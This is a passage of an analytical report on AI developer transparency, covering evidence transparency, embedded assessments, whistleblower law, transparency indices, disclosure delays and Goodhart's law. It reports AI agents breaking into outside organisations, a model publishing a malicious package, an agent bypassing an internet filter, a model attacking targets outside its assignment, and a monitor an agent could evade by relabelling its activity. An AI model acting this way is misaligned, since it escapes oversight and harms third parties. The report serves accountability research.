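Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verifying developers' claims is premature. Most of the claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and no company's public claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on the tests. She therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence, as scientists would, instead of marking existing claims true or false.

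She also wants investigators to publish as much of the evidence for their conclusions as they can. Readers would still have to trust that METR was not lying about what it saw, but they would not have to trust its interpretation.

Cotra expects three benefits. First, companies would learn from one another's published details, which legal and social obstacles make hard to share privately. Researchers already read rivals' system cards for practical ideas. Second, outside scientists could help set safety standards. They might weigh safety against speed differently from employees, because they would also suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from faster progress. Third, the public could tell good evaluators from bad ones, which would make it harder for a company to choose a friendly evaluator unnoticed.

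The third benefit is probably the most important for public transparency. If an evaluator publishes only "the risk is low," readers can't tell whether it spent months on the question or an afternoon. If it has to show its evidence, other scientists can see what it failed to test and can disagree with it without accusing anyone of dishonesty.

An evaluator with access to a developer's records can often verify precise claims about procedures, dates and coverage. One example is Anthropic's statement that it allowed 24 hours for stress tests before wide internal use of a model. Cotra's case against verification goes too far if it applies to claims like these. It is much stronger for claims about overall risk, where an evaluator may confirm every fact and still not know whether the conclusion follows.

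Cotra's own organisation, METR, has not fully achieved evidence transparency. Its report on the Hugging Face break-in described its methods but did not include its code or the prompts for the AI agents that helped with the analysis. Those agents were often unreliable, so readers might have found mistakes if they had seen the prompts. Cotra admits that limited staff and companies' intellectual property will always leave some gaps, but thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret it about as well as she can. This is plausible for the evidence METR published, but readers cannot reinterpret material it left out.

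### Embedded assessments

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, argue that evaluators working inside a developer should see as much as employees who do similar work. Other industries already have inspectors on site. America's nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and slaughterhouses that produce meat for people can't operate unless a federal inspector is present.

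Through this access, METR found that Anthropic's monitoring covered only activity that its systems labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's programming tool. An agent could change a single setting to relabel its activity and avoid the monitoring altogether. Someone who read only a description of the monitor, or tested it separately, might have concluded that it worked, because the weakness was in how the system decided what to send to the monitor.

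Timing affects how much an assessment can prove. A developer that can choose when to invite evaluators may do so when it expects a good result. A fixed schedule prevents this but gives the developer time to prepare. Unannounced visits, which food inspectors use, are harder to arrange when evaluators need security clearance and access to complicated systems. Charnock and colleagues prefer a continuous presence because internal systems change so quickly that a report may soon be out of date.

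Evaluators' pay should never depend on their findings. Evaluators who stay for years may also become too friendly with the people they assess, or hope for a job at the company. The paper suggests that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, rotate between companies and wait before joining a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. Colleagues outside the company could also review the findings. These rules are worthwhile, but strict ones could exclude many of the few people who can do the work.

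The paper compares four ways to inform the public:

| What the evaluator publishes | What readers can judge |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing, since they may not know that the assessment took place |
| A statement that it took place, with its purpose and dates | That someone looked, but not what they found |
| A summary of the findings, access and limitations | How serious the findings are, but not whether the evidence supports them |
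| A detailed report with methods and evidence | Most of the evaluator's reasoning, apart from redactions |

In Pozen's terms, an unannounced assessment is a deep secret, and one announced without details is a shallow secret. An announcement without details can still mislead people if they take the assessment as a sign of approval. Charnock and colleagues therefore recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer would respond by publishing which recommendations it intends to adopt, how it will adopt them, and why it rejects any important ones. However, detailed reports take longer to prepare and may make companies less willing to let evaluators in voluntarily.

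Under their proposal, the evaluator controls the text. The developer may correct factual errors within a set time and redact narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information, but it can't remove findings because they are embarrassing. The evaluator states whether the redactions affect its conclusions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed similar limits, allowing a company to redact only material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. He has also committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with continuing access, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised evaluators the kind of access employees have.

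Earlier agreements left the companies with more control. When METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. This right could affect the report even if OpenAI used it sparingly, because an evaluator who knows what a company can remove may leave out a disputed passage to save time. "Commercially sensitive" is also a broad category, and Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed show how much evidence a company can remove for such a reason.

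Some agreements might include an exit clause that lets the developer block the findings as long as the public learns the assessment's purpose and dates. This might persuade a reluctant company to take part, but it would bias what the public sees. If companies blocked the three worst of ten assessments, readers would see seven fairly reassuring reports. They could correct for this if they knew the clause existed and treated a missing report as bad news. A company would then find it harder to benefit from blocking a report, so the public should always be told about such clauses.

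Someone still has to decide disputes about redactions. An investor's opinion piece in Financial Express suggests that an independent reviewer with security expertise could determine what to withhold, while the public version would still record the evaluator's conclusion, the reasons for redactions and any material disagreement. This is a sensible addition to the embedded-assessment proposal, which leaves redaction to the developer within agreed limits. A reviewer would cause some delay and need access to the secret material, but neither the company nor the evaluator would rule on its own dispute.

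### Whistleblowers

Employees can reveal problems that auditors didn't think to look for. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act's transparency rules. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a danger or violation. Developers also can't use contracts, including confidentiality agreements, to prevent these reports.

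The act requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who made a report every month, and inform officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any who are accused. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. The court can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees. Wilson Sonsini notes that covered employees can bring these cases themselves, while only the Attorney General can seek the act's civil penalties.

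But the bill's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A product engineer who notices a dangerous flaw may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report violations, but a serious danger may not break any law. Legislators also removed contractors from the bill's protections. Embedded evaluators, who work for another organisation, don't seem to be covered either, so their agreements with developers should state that they may report serious dangers to the authorities.

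Similar protections take effect in Illinois in January 2027. New York's RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers, but the state's general labour law protects workers who report illegal conduct or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The EU's AI Act extends the EU whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors, and in some circumstances it protects people who go public, for example if the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

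SB 53's new protections would not cover the employees who told Axios. The act protects covered employees who report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, but it does not list journalists or the public. An employee who tells the state that an unreleased model is dangerous is therefore protected, but the report is exempt from public records requests, and the Attorney General publishes only anonymised totals and general information about such reports once a year.

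## How transparency is measured: scores and delays

Laws, evaluators and whistleblowers can show whether a particular claim is true, but comparing companies or years requires a measure that combines many disclosures. Some researchers give companies points or grades for what they have published or promised. Another method is to count the days between an event and its disclosure, which is simpler and in some ways harder to game.

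### A hundred yes-or-no questions

Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have produced the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that companies build many products on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes how the third edition was made.

Scoring starts with 100 questions, called indicators. Each has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, computing power and money. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its abilities, risks, safeguards and release. The last 36 cover what happens after release, including who uses the model, how the company enforces its rules and whether it has a policy to protect whistleblowers.

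The team then contacted 23 companies and asked each to report on its flagship model as of May 2025. Seven agreed. They had four weeks to answer, with up to two more on request. The team itself wrote reports for six other companies it considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic and xAI, using material the companies had already published. An AI agent built on Claude searched the same sources in parallel. For each company, it found information the researchers had missed on 8 to 17 indicators, and missed information they had found on 4 to 16. The researchers still had to check its findings, because some only looked relevant.

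Two members of the team independently scored each company on each indicator, giving one point if its answer met the standard and none if it didn't. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores and settled the other 138 by discussion. Every company, including those that had not taken part, then received its provisional score and had a week to respond. Many exchanged emails or met with the team. On average, companies clarified or updated 18.9 answers and gained 9.7 points. The final score is the total number of points, so every indicator counts equally.

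Almost a quarter of the average final score therefore came from the response stage. If a company publishes something new in its response, the public benefits, and if it points to a page the team overlooked, its score becomes more accurate. But companies that can spare staff to respond will do better than those that can't, and a small gap, such as Google's 41 points to Amazon's 39, means little.

A company can also earn a point without disclosing the fact in question. For example, if it trains its model on another firm's computers and doesn't know how much energy they used, it can earn the point by saying so and naming the firm. It can generally also earn a point if a contract forbids the disclosure, as long as it is clear about the contract. Admitting what is missing is part of transparency, but someone who sees only the total score can't tell these points from those earned by actual answers.

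### The 2025 scores

The thirteen companies averaged 40.69 points. The table also shows their results on the ten indicators about risks and model safeguards, which matter most for judging a model's dangers.

| Company | All 100 indicators | Ten indicators on risks and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 9 |
| Writer | 72 | 4 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 7 |
| Google | 41 | 3 |
| Amazon | 39 | 5 |
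| OpenAI | 35 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 2 |
| Meta | 31 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0 |
| xAI | 14 | 0 |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but only the higher figures produce the reported average.)

On the ten indicators, Anthropic and OpenAI tie for second place, while Writer, which sells AI to businesses, drops from second to sixth. Anthropic and OpenAI have low totals largely because they disclose almost nothing about what goes into their models, an area where each earned at most 3 of the 34 points. Every indicator has equal weight, so these missing points lower their totals substantially. A company can earn three points by publishing the energy, water and carbon figures for its final training run, but only one by publishing the thresholds at which it considers a risk unacceptable. That weighting might suit an environmental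 researcher, but for most other purposes the scores by topic are more useful than the total.

Companies disclosed little even about risks. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release, and only IBM gave outsiders what they needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer it was trained on.

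Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that secrecy is mostly a choice, since nothing prevented IBM from scoring 95. This is partly convincing, but the small model IBM describes cost about $10 million in total, by its own account, and its business customers want detailed documentation. A frontier developer's training methods are probably worth much more to rivals, so it would lose more by publishing them. It could still say how often it enforces its usage rules without revealing how it trains its models.

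The scores also show that developers that release a model's weights are not necessarily open about other things. The five developers with open flagship models averaged 50 points, compared with 35 for the other eight. But IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged about 81, account for the whole difference. The other three, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged about 30. Anyone can download DeepSeek's model, yet the company earned no points for disclosures about how people use it, what effects it has or how the company monitors it after release. Writer, which did not release its flagship model's weights, came second overall.

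### Why the yearly averages mislead

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 (rounded down to 40 in the paper's summary). The team measured something different each time, so these changes don't necessarily mean that companies opened up for a year and then closed again.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
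| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | The original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as six months earlier, but companies now submitted their own reports and could include information they had never published. On average, each company disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators. The public did learn more, but the rise in scores mainly shows that companies will disclose more when asked precise questions, not that they have become more open unprompted.

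The method mattered again in 2025, when companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points and those whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Part of this gap may exist because secretive companies are less willing to write reports. To check, the team compared scores on six indicators that a company can satisfy only with something already public, such as a log of changes to the model, so the method could make no difference. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. The second group therefore earned about three-quarters as many points as the first on these indicators, but less than half as many overall, so much of the overall gap probably comes from the method. Anthropic discussed its provisional score with the team, but might have scored higher if it had written its own report.

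Most of the fall after 2024 comes from a change in which companies were scored. The nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by an average of only five or six points, about a third of the overall drop of 17. Among these nine, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Mistral lost 37, Meta lost 29, OpenAI lost 14, and the other four lost fewer than ten each. The four newly scored companies averaged 21.5, which pulled the overall average down. The six companies in all three editions, however, gained an average of seven points between 2023 and 2025.

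The headline of the team's own summary, Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), is therefore more confident than the averages support. Individual answers are better evidence. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power in 2024 but gave no answer in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data and computing power it used. Meta still named the type of chip it trained its model on, but no longer said how many it used. Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports in 2024, compared with 30% in 2025. Some companies clearly became less open, but the index can't show by how much.

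No 2026 edition of the index seems to have appeared. Wan and colleagues published the 2025 paper in a journal in 2026, but the scores are still those from 2025. They are getting old. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists o3 as the model assessed for OpenAI and Claude 4 for Anthropic, and both companies have since released several newer models. A company's score also depends on which model it counts as its flagship. Mistral lost the point for open weights because the team assessed an open model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

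### Objections and replies

Seven companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, declined to take part. One company said that it wasn't an AI developer, another that this type of transparency didn't suit a company with business customers, and a third that its team was too busy. The reason about business customers is hard to accept, because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

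Google made a more serious objection, arguing that precise figures for computing power, together with a model's size and a summary of its training data, could help competitors or attackers reconstruct its methods. For 27 indicators, the team recorded a more general objection from Anthropic, that the information was proprietary. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the security concern but believe that companies can usefully describe how they protect their models from theft with little or no loss. Google and Anthropic both disclosed enough to earn the point on this subject. This answers the security concern well but not Google's commercial objection, since a company can lose its lead to a rival without anyone becoming less safe.

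The team changed the questions based on experience with earlier editions. Previously, a company could earn a point for the useless statement that its language model could generate text. The team now asks which abilities the company specifically trained the model to have. Where companies had refused to provide complete lists, such as every source of data, it now asks for only the five largest. These are sensible improvements, but they mean that scores from different editions are no longer directly comparable. The team could reduce this problem by scoring a few companies on both the old and new questions whenever it makes such changes.

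The team has also started giving companies an example of a satisfactory answer to each question. This has made answers more uniform, and IBM copied the format of the examples in almost all of its answers. The uniformity makes companies easier to compare, but companies also learn from the examples how to earn points. A company could eventually give the index excellent answers that its customers and critics never see.

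Wan and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The whole team works in the United States, and some questions may assume American or Western institutions. A Chinese speaker did extra searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek. One of the project's leaders helped write the EU's Code of Practice for AI developers, and another member joined Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. The team publishes the evidence and reasons for every score, so readers can check for bias.

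### Scoring promises

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined what twelve companies had committed to in their safety frameworks. Most of the team work at SaferAI, a nonprofit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance. They scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (exemplary). A company scores higher for writing "we will" than "we may consider", because outsiders can check whether it has kept a firm promise.

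Anthropic scored 34%, OpenAI 33%, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. These scores are low, but Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard. To estimate what is achievable now, they took the best score any company had earned on each criterion and combined them. For example, if one company scores 80% and 20% on two equally important criteria, and another scores 20% and 80%, both average 50%, but a company that copied the better practice on each would score 80%. Across all twelve frameworks, the combined score is 54%, three times the median. This calculation assumes that one company could adopt all these practices together, which nobody has yet shown.

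Some of the criteria concern public transparency directly. For commitments to share the results of risk tests, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64%, and Google DeepMind 43%. The lowest score was zero. All twelve companies scored zero on letting outside evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. METR and other evaluators therefore work under separate agreements, whose terms a company can negotiate differently each time.

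The rating covers only the text of the frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues admit that a company can score too high by promising more than it does, or too low by doing more than it promises. xAI's framework, for example, promised to share test results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study that found companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly, doing best on marking AI-generated content and worst on protecting model weights from theft. The rating also checks whether a commitment exists but not whether it is any good, so a company can get credit for a danger threshold that is far too high.

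Anthropic's 34% is for a May 2025 version of its framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third. The team discloses this and publishes its reasons for all 780 scores, so others can check whether G42 was favoured.

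This kind of rating could become more useful as states start to fine developers for breaking their own frameworks. Companies can reduce their risk of fines by promising less, but a public score gives them a reason to promise more. It is unclear which incentive is stronger, since the only penalty for a low score is some loss of reputation.

### A panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks, tries to judge what companies do as well as what they write. For the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The evidence came from public material and a survey. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), all the companies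 except Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI answered the survey.

Each expert graded each area, decided how much weight to give the evidence, and wrote a short justification. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba a D−, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Information sharing was one of the stronger areas. Anthropic received a B+ for it, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, but no other company got more than a D+.

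The panel considered conduct that a rating based only on documents would miss. Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy on paper, but the panel marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The panel also considered how models perform in safety tests, companies' military work, and whether companies' public statements match their positions on legislation. The Future of Life Institute concludes that companies' stated commitments don't reliably show what they do.

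These grades involve much more judgement than the Stanford points. Experts can weigh the evidence as they like, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. Some have strong views; David Krueger of the University of Montreal, for example, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely may reasonably ignore the existential safety grades but still find the information sharing grades useful.

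According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral objected that the institute's framework did not suit its approach. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that the institute had contacted Mistral many times and got no answer to its survey. Mistral has a point about safeguards, since it can't monitor or withdraw a downloaded model. But a company that releases open weights can still publish its safety tests, and Mistral also got a D− for information sharing.

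### What the three scores cover

Five of the companies that train the most advanced models appear in all three assessments:

| Company | Transparency index, 2025 | Framework rating | AI Safety Index, overall | AI Safety Index, information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 34% | C+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 35 | 33% | C | B− |
| Google | 41 | 20% | C | B− |
| Meta | 31 | 21% | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | 14 | 16% | F | D |

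Anthropic ranks first among the five companies and xAI last in all three assessments. This agreement is some evidence that the assessments measure something real, but it is weaker than it seems because the assessors read many of the same documents. A company could improve its results in all three by hiring a good writer for its safety framework.

The Stanford team scores what a company has disclosed about one released model. Many of the questions are about training and release, and one asks for a log of changes. None asks whether staff are using a stronger model that the public can't buy, or whether the company has paused any of its work. A developer could therefore score 100 without revealing something like Anthropic's Model 2.

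Stelling and colleagues score promises about future decisions. Companies did relatively well at explaining how they decide whether to continue developing or release a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. But the scores don't measure whether companies followed these procedures in a particular case. The Future of Life Institute's panel comes closest to assessing decisions themselves, although it can judge only what has become public. It criticised four companies for weakening their pledges to pause, and it advised OpenAI to assess a model's risks before wide internal use instead of afterwards.

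The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its index on 3 June 2026 and still presented that edition as current in December. Anthropic's models had broken into a real organisation's systems during tests as early as April, but the company did not disclose this until 30 July, so the experts who gave it the best grade could not have taken it into account. Late disclosure can benefit a company's score, so delays need measuring as well.

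### Counting the days

A full record of an incident has four dates: when it happened, when someone discovered it, when those affected heard about it, and when the public did. The time from the event to its discovery shows how well an organisation monitors its systems, and the time from discovery to notification shows how promptly it admits a problem. Dates leave little room for vague wording, unlike promises in a safety framework, and anyone can calculate the delays between them.

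The record for 2026 is incomplete, and a dash in the table marks a missing date.

| Incident or test | Event | Discovery | Notice to those affected | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | August | 10 September | – |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 20 July | Hugging Face knew before OpenAI | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
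| Anthropic's three breaches | From April | – | – | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| OpenAI agent that evaded an internet filter | 20 September | – | – | By 25 September, by OpenAI |
| UK test of GPT-6 Astra | Before its release on 3 September | During the test | Nobody, as the targets were simulated | 28 September, by the AI Security Institute |

The delay is clearest in the incident involving Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people. The government learned of the access to its portal 84 days after it happened. The access was discovered in August, so discovery took between 44 and 74 days, and the government heard 10 to 40 days later. Better monitoring could have led to an earlier discovery, but only faster reporting could have shortened the wait after it.

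Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack three days after it ended. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI learned four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published their detailed reports on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. The delay was therefore 3 days if measured to the first announcement, for which OpenAI deserves no credit, or 44 days if measured to the evidence that explained what had happened.

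Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had misconfigured some of its tests and that three of its models reached real organisations as a result. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. If the earliest breach was in April, at least 91 days passed before the public heard about it. Anthropic should get some credit for disclosing these incidents itself, and Reuters reported in September that it had disclosed a fourth. But anyone who ran the package in the meantime needed to know sooner so they could check their computers.

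OpenAI was much quicker to disclose an incident in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) describes an agent that got around a filter during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the training run and told the public within five days. Two incidents are too few to show that the company had improved, especially since it was already under scrutiny for the attack on Hugging Face. It may also be easier to admit an incident with no obvious victim.

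The British case was a test and harmed nobody. The AI Security Institute let a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra work in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model. This result became public 25 days after OpenAI began releasing Astra. Customers were not necessarily in danger, because the public version has the safeguards that the tested one lacked, but they could have used the result when deciding how much freedom to give the model. The delay in publishing a test of this kind is therefore better measured from the model's release than from the day of the test.

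The same method works for ordinary decisions. For example, the weeks between Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro and its publication of the model's safety results are a disclosure delay, even though nothing went wrong. Researchers could also measure the time between when a developer's staff begin to use a new model and when the public learns that it exists.

### Incidents that stay secret

The average disclosure delay can make secretive companies look good because it leaves out incidents that were never disclosed. Suppose two companies each have ten incidents. One discloses all ten after 40 days, while the other discloses two after 5 days and hides the rest. The second company's average delay is one-eighth as long, although the public knows about far fewer of its incidents.

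Disclosure delays also look shorter than they really are for recent periods. Suppose half of all incidents become public after 30 days and half after 300, for a true average of 165 days. Someone who looks at incidents from the past six months will find only the ones disclosed quickly and calculate an average of 30 days. The 2026 table probably has this bias, because some of the year's incidents may not become public until 2027 or later. For the same reason, a longer table the following year would not prove that incidents had become more common.

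Researchers can reduce the bias by recording who revealed each incident. If victims, journalists and former employees were the first to reveal six of a company's ten known incidents, the company is probably hiding others. Embedded evaluators could reduce it further by counting all the serious incidents in a quarter and publishing the total next to the number the developer disclosed. Publishing these totals would not reveal vulnerabilities or trade secrets.

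Singapore has called for immediate notice of incidents, but such a rule needs a starting date. California's 15-day limit runs from discovery, so a company that monitors its models badly is never late in reporting incidents it hasn't noticed. If the limit ran from the incident itself, even a careful company might miss it. Requiring companies to publish both dates would avoid having to choose, because readers could see how long a company took to discover an incident and how long it then took to report it.

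Immediate notice also has to be brief. On 16 July, OpenAI could not have told Hugging Face whose agents had attacked it, because OpenAI did not know. A company in that position can immediately send a few lines about what it has seen and which systems may be at risk, then send the cause and the evidence later. The people affected can start protecting themselves after the first message, and researchers can record a separate delay for each message.

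## When a transparency score says something about epistemic health

A transparency score is evidence about how well a society reasons only if the two are connected, and the connection could take three forms. Transparency might be part of epistemic health, because information has to reach people before they can use it. It might cause epistemic health, if outsiders use what developers publish to find errors. Or it might result from epistemic health, because a public that reasons well demands and gets openness.

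Any of these links would make open societies healthier than secretive ones on average, so a correlation can't show which of them holds. Social scientists have the same problem when they measure trust or service quality. As Kruasom explains in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (2026), an indicator can be a component, a cause, an effect or a proxy of the thing researchers want to measure, and even a good statistical fit doesn't settle which. But the three links make different predictions about a law that forces developers to disclose more:

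| Link | Effect of the law on epistemic health | Effect on the score as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Part | Health improves immediately, but only in that part | The score remains accurate for that part |
| Cause | Health improves later, if people read, criticise and respond | The score becomes weaker evidence at first and may partly recover |
| Sign | None | The score becomes weaker evidence |

If transparency counts as part of epistemic health, then greater transparency improves health partly by definition. Suppose transparency makes up a fifth of a health score, and a law raises the transparency score from 30 to 80 out of 100. The health score then rises by 10 points even if nobody reads the disclosures.

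This link is also weaker than it looks. Kruasom suggests asking whether leaving out an indicator would change the meaning of what one is measuring. A society can't be epistemically healthy without access to information, but developers' disclosures are only one source of it. If journalists and researchers supplied the same facts just as quickly, few people would call the society less healthy. Access to information is therefore part of epistemic health, and disclosure is one cause of that access.

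Changing a sign of a condition does not necessarily change the condition. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* uses the example of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. If depression causes the answers, a patient who recovers will answer differently, but paying a patient to give cheerful answers will not cure the depression. Similarly, a law can make a developer publish a safety framework without creating the kind of public that would have demanded it.

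To tell whether transparency causes epistemic health or is only a sign of it, researchers need cases in which a law forced disclosure, such as California's SB 53. Comparing what Californians and other Americans knew about AI before and after the law took effect would be hard to interpret, because developers publish their frameworks online, where Texans can read them too. Most comparisons between countries have the same problem. Anthropic's system cards are equally available in Britain and Kenya, so they can't explain why one public understands AI better than the other. Comparing the same society over time is more promising, although other things also change.

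### An example with invented numbers

In an invented example, 50 of 100 societies are epistemically healthy. Thirty-five of the healthy societies (70%) and 15 of the unhealthy ones (30%) have high transparency scores. If we know only that a society has a high score, the probability that it is healthy is 35 out of 50, or 70%, compared with 50% before we saw the score.

Now suppose that investors and foreign governments start to reward high scores. Unhealthy societies learn to earn them without reasoning any better, and 60% succeed. There are now 35 healthy and 30 unhealthy societies with high scores, so the same observation raises the probability of health only to 35 out of 65, or about 54%. The table adds two variations:

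| Situation | Healthy with a high score | Unhealthy with a high score | Chance of health, given a high score | Chance of health, given a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody pursues the score | 35 | 15 | 70% | 30% |
| Unhealthy societies pursue it | 35 | 30 | 54% | 43% |
| Healthy societies pursue it too, and 90% of them reach it | 45 | 30 | 60% | 20% |
| Unhealthy societies pursue it, and publishing makes 5 of them healthy | 40 | 25 | 62% | 43% |

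A low transparency score becomes stronger evidence of poor epistemic health when healthy societies also try to score well. Once almost all healthy societies publish, refusing to publish is a bad sign. A well-known disclosure standard may therefore be better for identifying the worst performers than the best.

In the last row, disclosure improves reasoning, and the number of healthy societies rises from 50 to 55. Yet a high score is weaker evidence of epistemic health than it was before anyone pursued one. A disclosure law can therefore improve reasoning and still weaken the indicator, so a weaker indicator is not in itself an argument against the law.

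The starting odds also matter. If only 20 of the 100 societies were healthy and nobody pursued the score, 14 healthy and 24 unhealthy societies would have high scores. A society with a high score would then have only a 37% chance of being healthy.

### Goodhart's law

The fall from 70% to 54% is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version, in which a statistical pattern usually breaks down once people try to use it to control something. The popular version is too strong for this example, because a high score still gives a little information about a society's epistemic health. It would give none only if unhealthy societies got high scores as often as healthy ones.

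Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms of Goodhart's law. In regressional Goodhart, the measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so whoever picks the highest scorer is partly selecting for luck. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. It describes regressional Goodhart as the easiest form to deal with, because one can use Bayes' theorem to discount the score, as in the example of the 100 societies.

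Extremal Goodhart occurs when a measure leaves the range in which it used to work. Fifty pages of evidence are more useful than none, but 50,000 pages may hide the important ones. This is harder to foresee, because experience with ordinary disclosure doesn't show when more disclosure will stop helping. Total research transparency would go far beyond anything developers have tried.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the measure doesn't cause the goal. As *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, changing one may then fail to affect the other. If transparency were only a sign of epistemic health, a disclosure law would increase transparency without improving epistemic health.

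In adversarial Goodhart, someone games the measure. *Measuring What Matters* (Mushkani, 2025) presents the AI Pluralism Index, which rates AI producers on transparency, accountability and how much influence they give the people they affect. Mushkani concedes that producers could improve their scores by publishing documents without changing what they do.

Pursuing a measure too hard can be useless or harmful. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law. For example, a developer's safety team wastes time if it writes reports nobody needs, and does harm if it writes them instead of testing models.

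El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the outcome depends on how the gaps between the measure and the goal are distributed, with harm more likely if very large gaps are not too rare. A developer that slightly overstates its test results creates a small gap, while one that documents its products perfectly but hides its most dangerous model creates a huge one. If developers of the second kind exist, one of them may well win an award for the highest score.

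El-Mhamdi and Hoang's result assumes that the size of the gap is independent of the goal, which is doubtful here because the least healthy societies may also have the most to hide. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop this assumption. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect if extreme values of both the goal and the gap are very rare. If large gaps are more common, they construct a case in which people over-optimise the measure. Before applying these results to AI, researchers would have to find out how large the gaps between disclosure and practice usually are.

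### Four cases in which the score misleads

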